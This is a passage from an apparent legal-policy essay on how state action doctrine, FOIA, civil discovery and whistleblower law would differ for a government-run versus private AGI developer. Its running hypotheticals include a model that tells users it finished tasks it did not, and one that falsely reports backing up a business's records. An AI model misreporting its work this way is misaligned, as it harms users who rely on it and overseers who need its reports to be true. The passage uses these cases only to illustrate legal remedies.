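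This is a good answer to the charge that labs publish only flattering news, but it is less convincing as an answer to the concern that labs choose what to report on. Hugging Face was a victim of the incident and could have spoken for itself, so OpenAI was less free to stay silent than it would have been about a problem confined to its own network. A lab that invites testers also decides which systems they may examine and whether to invite them back. SB 53 limits that choice by requiring a report on every new frontier model, which makes a missing report noticeable. But the lab still writes the report, and the state needs people who can tell whether it is complete.

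There are few such people, and the labs want to hire them too. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. A third now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports.

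## Constitutional rights against government and against companies

Most rights in the US Constitution limit what government, but not companies, may do to people. This counts in favor of a government AGI project, because an American could accuse it of violating the Constitution but could rarely accuse a private lab of the same.

Claims against an AI operator under the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment fail unless the operator is part of the government or acting for it. Suppose a model refuses to argue for a national ban on data centers, and its operator searches users' conversations to find out who requested the argument. A user might object under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, or the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. If the operator then closed the user's account, the user might also object under the Fifth, which requires fair procedure ("due process") and, as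 courts read it, equal protection.

### When a company counts as the government

Lawyers call this threshold the *state action doctrine*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) explains it through a dispute over public access television. New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access channels. Two producers made a film accusing the nonprofit of neglecting East Harlem. It showed the film but later barred them from its facilities, and they sued under the First Amendment. They lost by five votes to four because the nonprofit was private. The majority listed three situations in which a private organization does count as a state actor:

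- It performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed.
- The government compels it to take the action in dispute.
- It acts jointly with the government.

Very few functions pass the first test. Running elections does, but supplying electricity does not. Building AI almost certainly doesn't either, since companies have done it for decades. The U.S. Supreme Court added that a government license, contract, monopoly or heavy regulation does not turn a company into a state actor. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* criticizes the Court's decision for putting property interests ahead of speech.

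But the government can't escape the Constitution by setting up a company. In 1992 the artist Michael Lebron rented a billboard in New York's Penn Station for a political advertisement, and Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, refused to display it. Under the law that created it, Amtrak was not a government agency. The U.S. Supreme Court still treated it as part of the government in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue government goals and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could bring back segregated trains by running them through a company it owned.

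The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) confirmed that the government's actual control over an entity matters more than the label Congress gives it. The government held most of Amtrak's stock, chose most of its board, set its goals and had given it more than $41 billion in subsidies. Lebron was able to sue Amtrak but lost when his case returned to the appeals court, which ruled that Amtrak could keep political advertising off the billboard.

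A lab that the government took over would be a harder case than one it created. In 2008 a federal agency took control of Fannie Mae, a mortgage company in financial trouble. A contractor later claimed that Fannie Mae had ended her work because of something she had said. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit rejected her constitutional claim because the government's control was not permanent. In 2021 the First Circuit ruled the same way against homeowners challenging foreclosures, although the "temporary" control had lasted almost 13 years. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh doubts that the length of control should matter (*Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes, Despite Federal Takeover*, The Volokh Conspiracy).

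The table applies these decisions to AI developers.

| Developer | Would the Constitution bind it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Yes | It is the government |
| New corporation that Congress creates to build AGI, with a permanent government majority on its board | Yes | It meets all three conditions in *Lebron* |
| Existing lab in which the government acquires a majority | Uncertain, and probably not if the control is temporary | Congress did not create it |
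| Lab with a 5% public stake | No, except for acts the government compels or joins | A minority shareholder does not control it |
| Independent contractor | Usually not, with the same exception | A contract alone does not make it a state actor |

Sanders's bill would fall near the middle. The public's stake could be permanent, but Congress would not have created the labs, and half of the votes would not guarantee a majority of directors.

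A small stake can also come with special powers. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes the "golden share" that the government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto certain decisions, and within months officials had used it to stop a plant in Illinois from closing. If the government used a similar veto to stop a lab from changing how its model discussed data centers, a user could argue that the government had compelled that decision, though the lab's other decisions would still be private.

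### A model that takes sides

If a private lab's model won't produce arguments for a ban, the user has no First Amendment claim, but can complain or switch to a competitor's model. Courts could well decide that even a government model doesn't have to treat both sides equally.

The government normally may not favor one viewpoint when it regulates other people's speech. But under the *government speech doctrine*, which Schiller (2025) studies in *Covert Coercion*, it may take sides when it speaks for itself, because governing requires choosing between views. For example, Congress can pay to promote democracy abroad without also paying to promote fascism.

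In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the Supreme Court held that license plates were government speech, so Texas could refuse to issue plates with a Confederate flag. The Court considered whether governments had historically used plates to communicate, whether the public would think the government was speaking, and whether the government kept editorial control.

For a chatbot, the first question has no clear answer because the technology is new. The public would probably see a federal chatbot's answers as official. The government would also control the model's training and instructions, although it could not predict every answer. A court could therefore treat the model's refusal as government speech.

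The best counterargument is that people use chatbots to produce their own speech. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that barred government-funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, reasoning that the lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government. A letter to a newspaper that a citizen writes with a model's help is arguably the citizen's speech too. The user would have a stronger claim if officials closed the account because of the user's opinions, since that would punish private speech.

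Defenders of the government speech doctrine expect voters to punish officials who abuse it. As Schiller points out, voters can't do this if they don't know that the government is speaking, which is a particular danger when officials privately pressure a company. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into suppressing speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

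Proving such pressure is difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had disappeared sued over the Biden administration's contacts with the platforms. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm. A user of a partly controlled lab could have the same problem. If nobody could tell who had told the model to avoid discussing data centers, a court might never rule on the First Amendment question.

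### Searching users' conversations

The Fourth Amendment does not stop a private lab from searching the conversations on its computers. Privacy laws and the lab's privacy policy may limit such searches, but many policies permit them for safety. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviews some conversations and may report serious threats to the police. The police can generally use what a company finds on its own initiative. They need legal authority to make the company hand over more, normally a warrant if they want the contents of a conversation.

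If the government runs the model, it already has users' conversations. The Fourth Amendment would apply, but it might protect users less than they expect. The Supreme Court has long held that people who confide in someone take the risk that the listener is a government informer. Officials could argue that anyone who types a question into a federal chatbot has knowingly shared it with the government.

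A public hospital in South Carolina tested pregnant patients' urine for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that this was an unconstitutional search unless the patients had consented, because people do not expect a hospital to use their tests to collect evidence against them. Users of a federal chatbot could cite the case to make a similar argument, but the government could weaken it with a login notice warning that officials may read everything.

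Private ownership has a practical advantage because a company stands between its users and the police, and can demand a warrant and challenge an improper one in court. But this protection depends on the company being willing to resist. It would also do little for people whose conversations the government collected elsewhere and searched with a model it had bought.

### Fair procedure and equal treatment

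Two Supreme Court cases show that a customer's constitutional rights can depend on who owns the utility. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private company cut off a woman's electricity. She argued that she should have had notice and a hearing, but the Court held that the Constitution did not apply to the company. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a city-owned utility cut off a family that had disputed its bills. The Court ruled that the utility had to tell customers how they could challenge a bill before it disconnected them.

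A public AI service might likewise have to explain why it was closing an account and let the user respond. But due process protects only life, liberty and property, and the Memphis family had a property interest because state law gave them a right to continued service. A user of a free chatbot that the government could withdraw at any time might have no such interest.

Whether the government or a company owns the model matters less for equal treatment. The Constitution would forbid the federal government from deliberately making its model serve people worse because of their race. But since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), unequal results alone have not been enough to prove a violation. If the model unintentionally understood some dialects poorly, their speakers would probably have no constitutional remedy. Statutes can go further, and they can bind companies too. Illinois, for example, forbids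 employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on applicants, even if the effect is unintended.

### Rights without remedies

A person who has a constitutional right must still persuade a court to hear the case. Federal courts require *standing*, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Secrecy can make standing impossible to prove.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The plaintiffs often spoke with people abroad who were likely targets, and some had begun traveling to meet them in person to avoid surveillance. Because the government kept its targets secret, the plaintiffs could not show that interception of their own conversations was "certainly impending", and the Supreme Court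 dismissed the case by five votes to four.

Months later, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about a different program, which collected Americans' telephone records, including a court order to the phone company Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now show that the government had its records. It sued, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the program unlawful. Without the leak, the ACLU would probably have lacked standing too. If a classified AGI model searched for someone or labeled them a threat, that person would usually have no such document, and the government might invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold one.

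A plaintiff who has standing can ask a court to order the government to stop, and a criminal defendant can ask a judge to exclude illegally obtained evidence. Compensation is much harder to get. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages after they had searched his home without a warrant. Since 1980, it has refused to extend that decision to new situations.

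*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made an extension of *Bivens* even less likely. Robert Boule, an innkeeper near the Canadian border, claimed that a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground and then, after he complained, prompted a tax audit. The Court rejected both claims for damages. It held that judges should not allow a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create it. A claim over a national security program's search of chatbot conversations would almost certainly count as new. Federal agencies can't be sued for damages under *Bivens*, even when they are organized as corporations.

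Congress has provided some alternatives. The Privacy Act lets people sue an agency that willfully misuses its records about them, but only for financial losses. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows negligence suits, but its *discretionary function exception* bars claims over officials' policy judgments, even poor ones.

*Allen v. United States* shows how much this exception can cover. Between 1951 and 1962, the government conducted about 100 above-ground nuclear tests in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people sued, blaming the fallout for cancers and deaths. A judge heard 24 representative claims and in 1984 ruled for the plaintiffs in ten, finding that officials had negligently failed to monitor the fallout and warn the people living nearby. The appeals court reversed the judgment in 1987, holding that how to monitor and warn was a policy decision, so the government was immune. In 1990 Congress created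 a fund that offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers.

Officials who chose how thoroughly to test an AGI model before deploying it could claim the same immunity, while a private lab that made the same choice could face a negligence suit. Congress could narrow this gap by giving the project specific, mandatory rules. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a suit by a family whose baby had caught polio from a vaccine. Officials had allegedly licensed the vaccine without receiving data that regulations required, and the exception did not apply because they had no choice about following those regulations.

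People who sue companies also need standing in federal court, and consumer contracts often require private arbitration instead of a lawsuit. But they don't have to overcome the government's immunity, and state courts often have looser rules on standing.

### The rights of AI companies

Companies have constitutional rights of their own. The government usually needs a warrant or consent to search a company's private offices, and it can't take a company's property without compensation. The Cato Institute cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that Sanders's plan to take half of the labs' stock would violate the compensation rule. Companies also have free speech rights, and in August 2026 a federal court found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

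Courts have not settled how far these rights cover AI models, including whether a model's output is speech. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a close attachment to one of its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at that early stage, that the output was speech, so the case could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had addressed the question.

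Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects model outputs. Volokh and some others lean toward protecting them, while Peter Salib argues that nobody is communicating when a model produces text. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They think the First Amendment likely protects text that a person uses a model to create, but gives the model no rights of its own. They would probably extend protection to a model's algorithms but not its weights.

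Developers may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection for the choices they make before a model produces anything. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) examines documents such as Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how companies want their models to behave. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a company's First Amendment claim may weaken as it hands decisions to machine learning. McMullan and Frazier reply that identifiable people write these documents to express values, so the government generally can't dictate those values. It could still require companies to publish the documents, refuse to buy models it dislikes, and regulate what AI systems do.

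Doğa Özden, then a law student, goes further in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, arguing that training a model on a set of values is also expression. Özden relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. If training were not protected, Özden argues, Congress could pass a "Patriotic AI Act" requiring every model to support the president's policies. The theory would also limit what the government could do under the Defense Production Act. If the Constitution protected only a model's outputs, the Pentagon might be able to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, since the Pentagon would then be running the model.

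Companies can use the same rights to block laws meant to hold them to account. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the reports probably compelled the company to speak on controversial subjects. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) warns that the First Amendment is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself". Özden thinks transparency laws such as California's SB 53 would survive because they don't tell companies which values to teach their models. That is plausible for reports of safety incidents, but a law that required a lab to explain its model's political views would be more vulnerable.

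If the government took over a lab completely, the lab would lose this protection. It would be easier to regulate, because it could no longer go to court to resist an audit or a safety rule from Congress. But it also couldn't sue if the president ordered it to make its model support the administration. Its users might have no claim either, because a court could treat the model's answers as government speech. An order that would probably be unconstitutional if officials gave it to a private lab could therefore be lawful inside a government project, unless Congress had prohibited it.

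## Getting documents: records requests and lawsuits

The best evidence of how a developer handled a risk is usually in its own files. Outsiders have two main ways to force a developer to hand them over. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency. *Discovery* is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and testimony. FOIA doesn't apply to companies, so outsiders usually need discovery to get more from a private lab than AI statutes and securities law require it to publish.

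Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes tells users it has finished a task when it hasn't, and they write a report for their superiors. The two routes would give an outsider very different chances of reading the report.

### Requesting the report from an agency

If a federal project wrote the report, a journalist could request it from the agency under FOIA. The journalist would not need to be an American citizen or give a reason, but would have to describe the report well enough for staff to find it.

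The agency normally has 20 working days to decide, plus ten more in unusual circumstances, such as when the records are in several offices. It must make a reasonable search, but its own staff choose where to look. Congress has excused the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and some other intelligence agencies from searching many of their operational files.

Staff then check the report against FOIA's nine exemptions. They must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, they have been allowed to withhold the exempt material only if they have a reason to expect that releasing it would cause harm, or if another law forbids its release.

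A journalist who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal to a more senior official, and can then sue in federal court. If the agency misses its deadline for answering the request, the journalist can sue without appealing. The refusal counts as the injury needed to sue, so the journalist doesn't have to show harm from the model. The agency must justify what it withheld, usually with sworn statements and a list describing each document, and the judge can read the documents privately.

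### The exemptions that matter most

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and a classified project would probably rely on it first. Officials may not classify information just to avoid embarrassment, but the journalist would have to accuse them of this without having seen the report. In 1974 Congress gave judges the power to decide whether officials had classified a document properly, overriding President Ford's veto. Judges still give agencies' sworn statements substantial weight and rarely order the release of classified records.

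Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA paid researchers at universities and hospitals to study mind control, and some of them gave people drugs without their knowledge. A lawyer and a doctor later requested the names of the researchers and institutions. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names because a 1947 law told its director to protect "intelligence sources and methods". The Court read "sources" broadly and held that the director's judgment deserved "great deference". An AGI project inside an intelligence agency could use the same law to hide who had tested its model.

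Exemption 5 covers internal discussions that come before a decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Sierra Club had requested draft opinions in which government biologists concluded that a proposed rule on power plants would endanger protected species. The agency proposing the rule changed it, and the final opinion found no such danger. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government could withhold the drafts. An AGI project could similarly withhold a draft advising against a model's release, even if nothing in it was classified. Raw test results would be harder to withhold, because this exemption mainly protects opinions and advice.

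Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtains from someone else. It would apply if a private lab had written the report and shared it with a federal agency. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each store had received in food stamps. Many lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Labs keep most of their test results private, so they could easily meet this standard. If the project were nationalized, Exemption 4 would be largely irrelevant to its own research, but Exemption 1 would usually protect that research more strongly.

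### Requests about government AI

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop news organizations from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency refused to say whether such records existed. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted that an agency can give this answer, now called a *Glomar response*, when confirming that records exist would reveal a secret. A project could answer the request for the deception report in the same way, because acknowledging a report on a model would confirm that the model existed.

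An agency can lose this protection if officials discuss the subject publicly. In 2013 an appeals court rejected a Glomar response about CIA drone strikes because the president and other officials had already spoken publicly about the agency's interest in them. A leak to a newspaper normally doesn't have the same effect.

Requests about AI have had mixed results. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. The commission argued that FOIA didn't apply to it. A judge disagreed, and the group obtained internal presentations. But when The Intercept requested records of Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, the Pentagon found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. In 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union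 sued for studies and plans on the NSA's use of AI. An AGI project would probably support military operations, as Maven did, whereas the commission mostly wrote advice.

### A slower system

Even requests that raise no security question can take a long time. Federal agencies ended fiscal year 2025 with 339,671 overdue requests, 27% more than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Agencies took an average of 49 days to process a simple request. The Pentagon took an average of 195 days to process an appeal, compared with 44 at the Department of Homeland Security.

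In 2025 agencies fully granted 9.5% of the FOIA requests they processed. Brechner's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* puts the figures for the previous two years at 12% and 16%. These percentages make FOIA look worse than it is, because they count duplicates and requests for which agencies found no records. When agencies reviewed records for release, they released everything in 19% of cases, part in 75% and nothing in 6%.

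But the averages are a poor guide to how an AGI project would respond. Sixty percent of all requests go to Homeland Security, many of them from people seeking their own immigration files. Classification accounted for only 0.21% of the exemptions that agencies cited, but an AGI project would cite it in response to a request for the deception report.

Staff cuts have made the delays worse. OGIS, the federal FOIA ombudsman, found that full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year. NOTUS's *Trump administration dismantling FOIA* cites a Washington Post count of at least 26 cases in which agencies told courts that staff cuts had reduced their ability to respond. An administration can therefore weaken this check on its own projects without changing the law.

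### Suing for the same report

If a private lab wrote the report and kept it, the journalist would have no right to see it. Someone would need a legal claim against the lab to get it. For example, a small business might lose its records because the model falsely reported that it had backed them up. The business could sue and ask for the report as evidence that the lab knew about the problem.

A plaintiff would first have to describe facts that made its claim plausible, usually before discovery began. A plaintiff who only suspects wrongdoing therefore can't normally use discovery to find out whether there is a case. This requirement can defeat even a rich plaintiff. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had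 failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them.

If the claim survived, the business could request any document that was relevant and worth the cost of producing, and the lab would have 30 days to respond. The lab could withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and material it had prepared for the lawsuit. But most federal courts don't recognize a privilege for a company's candid criticism of itself, so the lab would probably have to hand over the kind of self-critical report that an agency could withhold under Exemption 5. A lab that expected lawsuits could improve its chances of withholding test results by having lawyers commission the testing.

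Producing the report would not make it public. The judge could issue a *protective order* allowing only the business, its lawyers and its experts to read it. If the two sides then settled, the business might agree to return or destroy its copy. The public would have the best chance of seeing the report if one side used it in a court filing, because court records are presumptively public and a judge needs a reason to seal them.

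### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to build AI models. Other news organizations and authors brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work or replaced it as a source of information, and the best evidence was in users' conversations.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed. The news organizations asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI stores. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the news organizations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

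Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. Even those unrelated to the articles could matter to OpenAI's defense that its use of the articles was fair. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Users had a real interest in privacy, but the judges considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order enough to protect it.

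The order let the plaintiffs search the records themselves, which FOIA requesters almost never get to do. A requester who thinks an agency has missed a document can only challenge the agency's sworn account of its search. But the public did not gain the same access to the ChatGPT conversations. The protective order governs how the plaintiffs can use them, and users had no say in whether the plaintiffs' lawyers would read their conversations.

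In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also ordered it to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal.

A plaintiff still depends on its opponent to preserve and disclose evidence honestly. In July the news organizations asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that they argued an employee's testimony contradicted what OpenAI had told them about its ability to search its data. The allegation may be wrong, but they could make it only because they had questioned the employee under oath.

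Some of the evidence became public on September 17, nearly three years into the case. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reports that a Microsoft director had described the use of news articles as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the head of ChatGPT calling AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers. These messages show two people's views and don't settle whether the companies broke the law. Both sides asked Judge Stein to decide the case without a trial. In early November the publishers were still waiting for that ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

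### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit mission. His case revealed more about how OpenAI makes decisions than the copyright case did. In a November 2017 journal entry, Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it became a for-profit company months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial.

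The testimony also covered safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said his statement was untrue, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, said he had thought about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Former directors and executives had to answer questions about the dismissal in public at the trial.

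On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that Musk's lawyer planned to appeal. In Bovens's terms, the case went through the informing and questioning stages but led to no consequences.

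The case was also unusual. Few people can afford to fight OpenAI through a three-week trial, and Musk owned a competitor that stood to gain if OpenAI lost. His lawyers had to pursue evidence that served his claims, so Murati's account of the safety board came out in a dispute about whether Altman was trustworthy. Someone concerned mainly about the model itself would probably have had no right to sue.

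### When the evidence is a state secret

People can also seek discovery from a government project, but someone who challenges an agency's decision is normally limited to the records the agency compiled when making it. Someone who sues for damages can seek other records too, unless immunity blocks the suit. The government can then invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. The department head must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger.

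The Supreme Court set out these rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Court accepted the government's claim of privilege without reading the report. The daughter of one of the men found a declassified copy in 2000. It contained little about the equipment but described an engine fire and a failure to install required heat shields. The families asked the courts to reopen the case and lost. A judge who accepted a similar claim about the deception report without reading it could make the same mistake.

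Two Supreme Court decisions in March 2022 strengthened the state secrets privilege. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner whom the CIA had tortured wanted testimony from two psychologists who had worked for the agency as contractors. The testimony was for a criminal investigation in Poland, where the CIA had reportedly held him. The Court blocked the request even though the Polish site was widely known, because confirmation by the contractors would have amounted to confirmation by the CIA. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, Muslims in California accused the FBI of spying on them because of their religion. The Court unanimously rejected their argument that a 1978 law, which lets judges review surveillance records in private, had replaced the privilege in such cases.

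The government can also use the privilege in lawsuits between private parties. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it arranged flights that took them to be tortured. The government intervened, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case six to five. A private lab that built models for the Pentagon might gain the same protection. The business that lost its backups could probably still sue over a commercial model, but the government might be able to block a suit by someone harmed by a classified version.

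### Which route reaches which facts

The table compares an outsider's chances of learning different facts about a classified government project, an unclassified one and a private lab.

| What the outsider wants to know | Classified project, through FOIA | Unclassified project, through FOIA | Private lab, through discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it spends its money | Some contracts and totals, perhaps | Usually a good deal, with business secrets removed | Only if spending matters to the lawsuit |
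| What its safety tests found | Very little | Test results more often than advice | A good deal, if the tests relate to the injury |
| Why its leaders overruled a warning | Almost nothing | Little, because of Exemption 5 | A good deal, from messages and sworn testimony |
| How its model treats users | Very little | Some, with personal details removed | A good deal, as in the New York Times case |
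| Whether a secret model exists | Possibly only a Glomar response | Usually an answer | Nothing, unless someone already has grounds to sue |

A journalist could learn more from an unclassified government project than from a private lab, because people can file FOIA requests without having been harmed and can publish what an agency releases. Someone harmed by the model would usually learn more from a private lab, but might have to keep the information confidential. Both would find it hardest to get documents from a classified project.

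Both routes are slow. The messages in the New York Times case became public almost three years after the paper sued, and FOIA lawsuits can also last for years. By the time anyone read the deception report, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

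## Protection for insiders who report wrongdoing

An insider can warn others while a model is still in training, long before a records request or lawsuit produces documents. Suppose an engineer learns that her team is training a more powerful model without the required safety review. She thinks the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and her manager has told her to drop the subject. Her options depend on whether she works for the government or a private lab.

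### Reporting from inside a classified project

If an intelligence agency such as the NSA ran the project, the engineer could not rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most federal employees but excludes intelligence staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019), the alternative is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets intelligence employees and contractors take a complaint meant for Congress to an inspector general.

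The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity. Disagreements about policy don't count, and officials might argue that training a model isn't an intelligence activity. Under the act's original timetable, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. A credible complaint goes to the agency's head, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the engineer can contact the committees herself, but only after notifying the agency's head and getting instructions on contacting them securely.

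In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and the administration released it within three weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide which complaints are urgent. An engineer who reported wrongdoing at a nationalized AGI project would therefore depend heavily on an official whom the president can replace.

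### Reprisals and clearances

The 1998 act created a procedure but no specific protection from reprisals. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 provided the first such protection in 2012. Congress passed a similar protection in 2014, now in the U.S. Code as *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. Officials may not fire, demote or threaten the engineer for a lawful disclosure to her superiors, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence or the congressional intelligence committees. She must reasonably believe it shows a violation of law or rules, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

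The ban covers a wide range of problems, but Congress left its enforcement to the president and gave the engineer no right to sue. *Making Lawful Disclosures*, a guide from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that her agency's inspector general would review her claim first. She could then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review, but the reviewers can only recommend a remedy. The ban doesn't apply if the agency's head uses special powers to dismiss her "in the interest of the United States" and notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

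Officials could also force a whistleblower out by revoking her security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not examine the Navy's reasons, because deciding whom to trust with secrets is the executive branch's job unless Congress provides otherwise. A 2012 presidential directive and a later statute forbid officials to revoke a clearance as a reprisal, but the statute doesn't let anyone sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

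### Telling the press

Directive 19 protects only disclosures through official channels, as Aftergood (2012) pointed out in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*. If the engineer gave a reporter classified details about the model, prosecutors could charge her under the Espionage Act of 1917, which carries up to ten years in prison per offense. Courts have not accepted the public's need to know as a defense. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to 63 months in prison for sending a news site one report about Russian election hacking.

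Using official channels first does not protect someone who later goes to the press. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, had helped the Pentagon's inspector general examine a wasteful surveillance program before he contacted a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with crimes carrying up to 35 years in prison. They dropped those charges just before trial, and he received a year's probation after pleading guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

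An employee of an unclassified federal project would have much more freedom. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. The government fired her in 2004, and the federal appeals board ordered her reinstatement in 2011. An engineer outside the intelligence agencies could speak publicly about a dangerous model if the information was not classified and no statute barred its release. If she were fired, she might wait years to get her job back, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the appeals board's members at will.

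### If a contractor employs her

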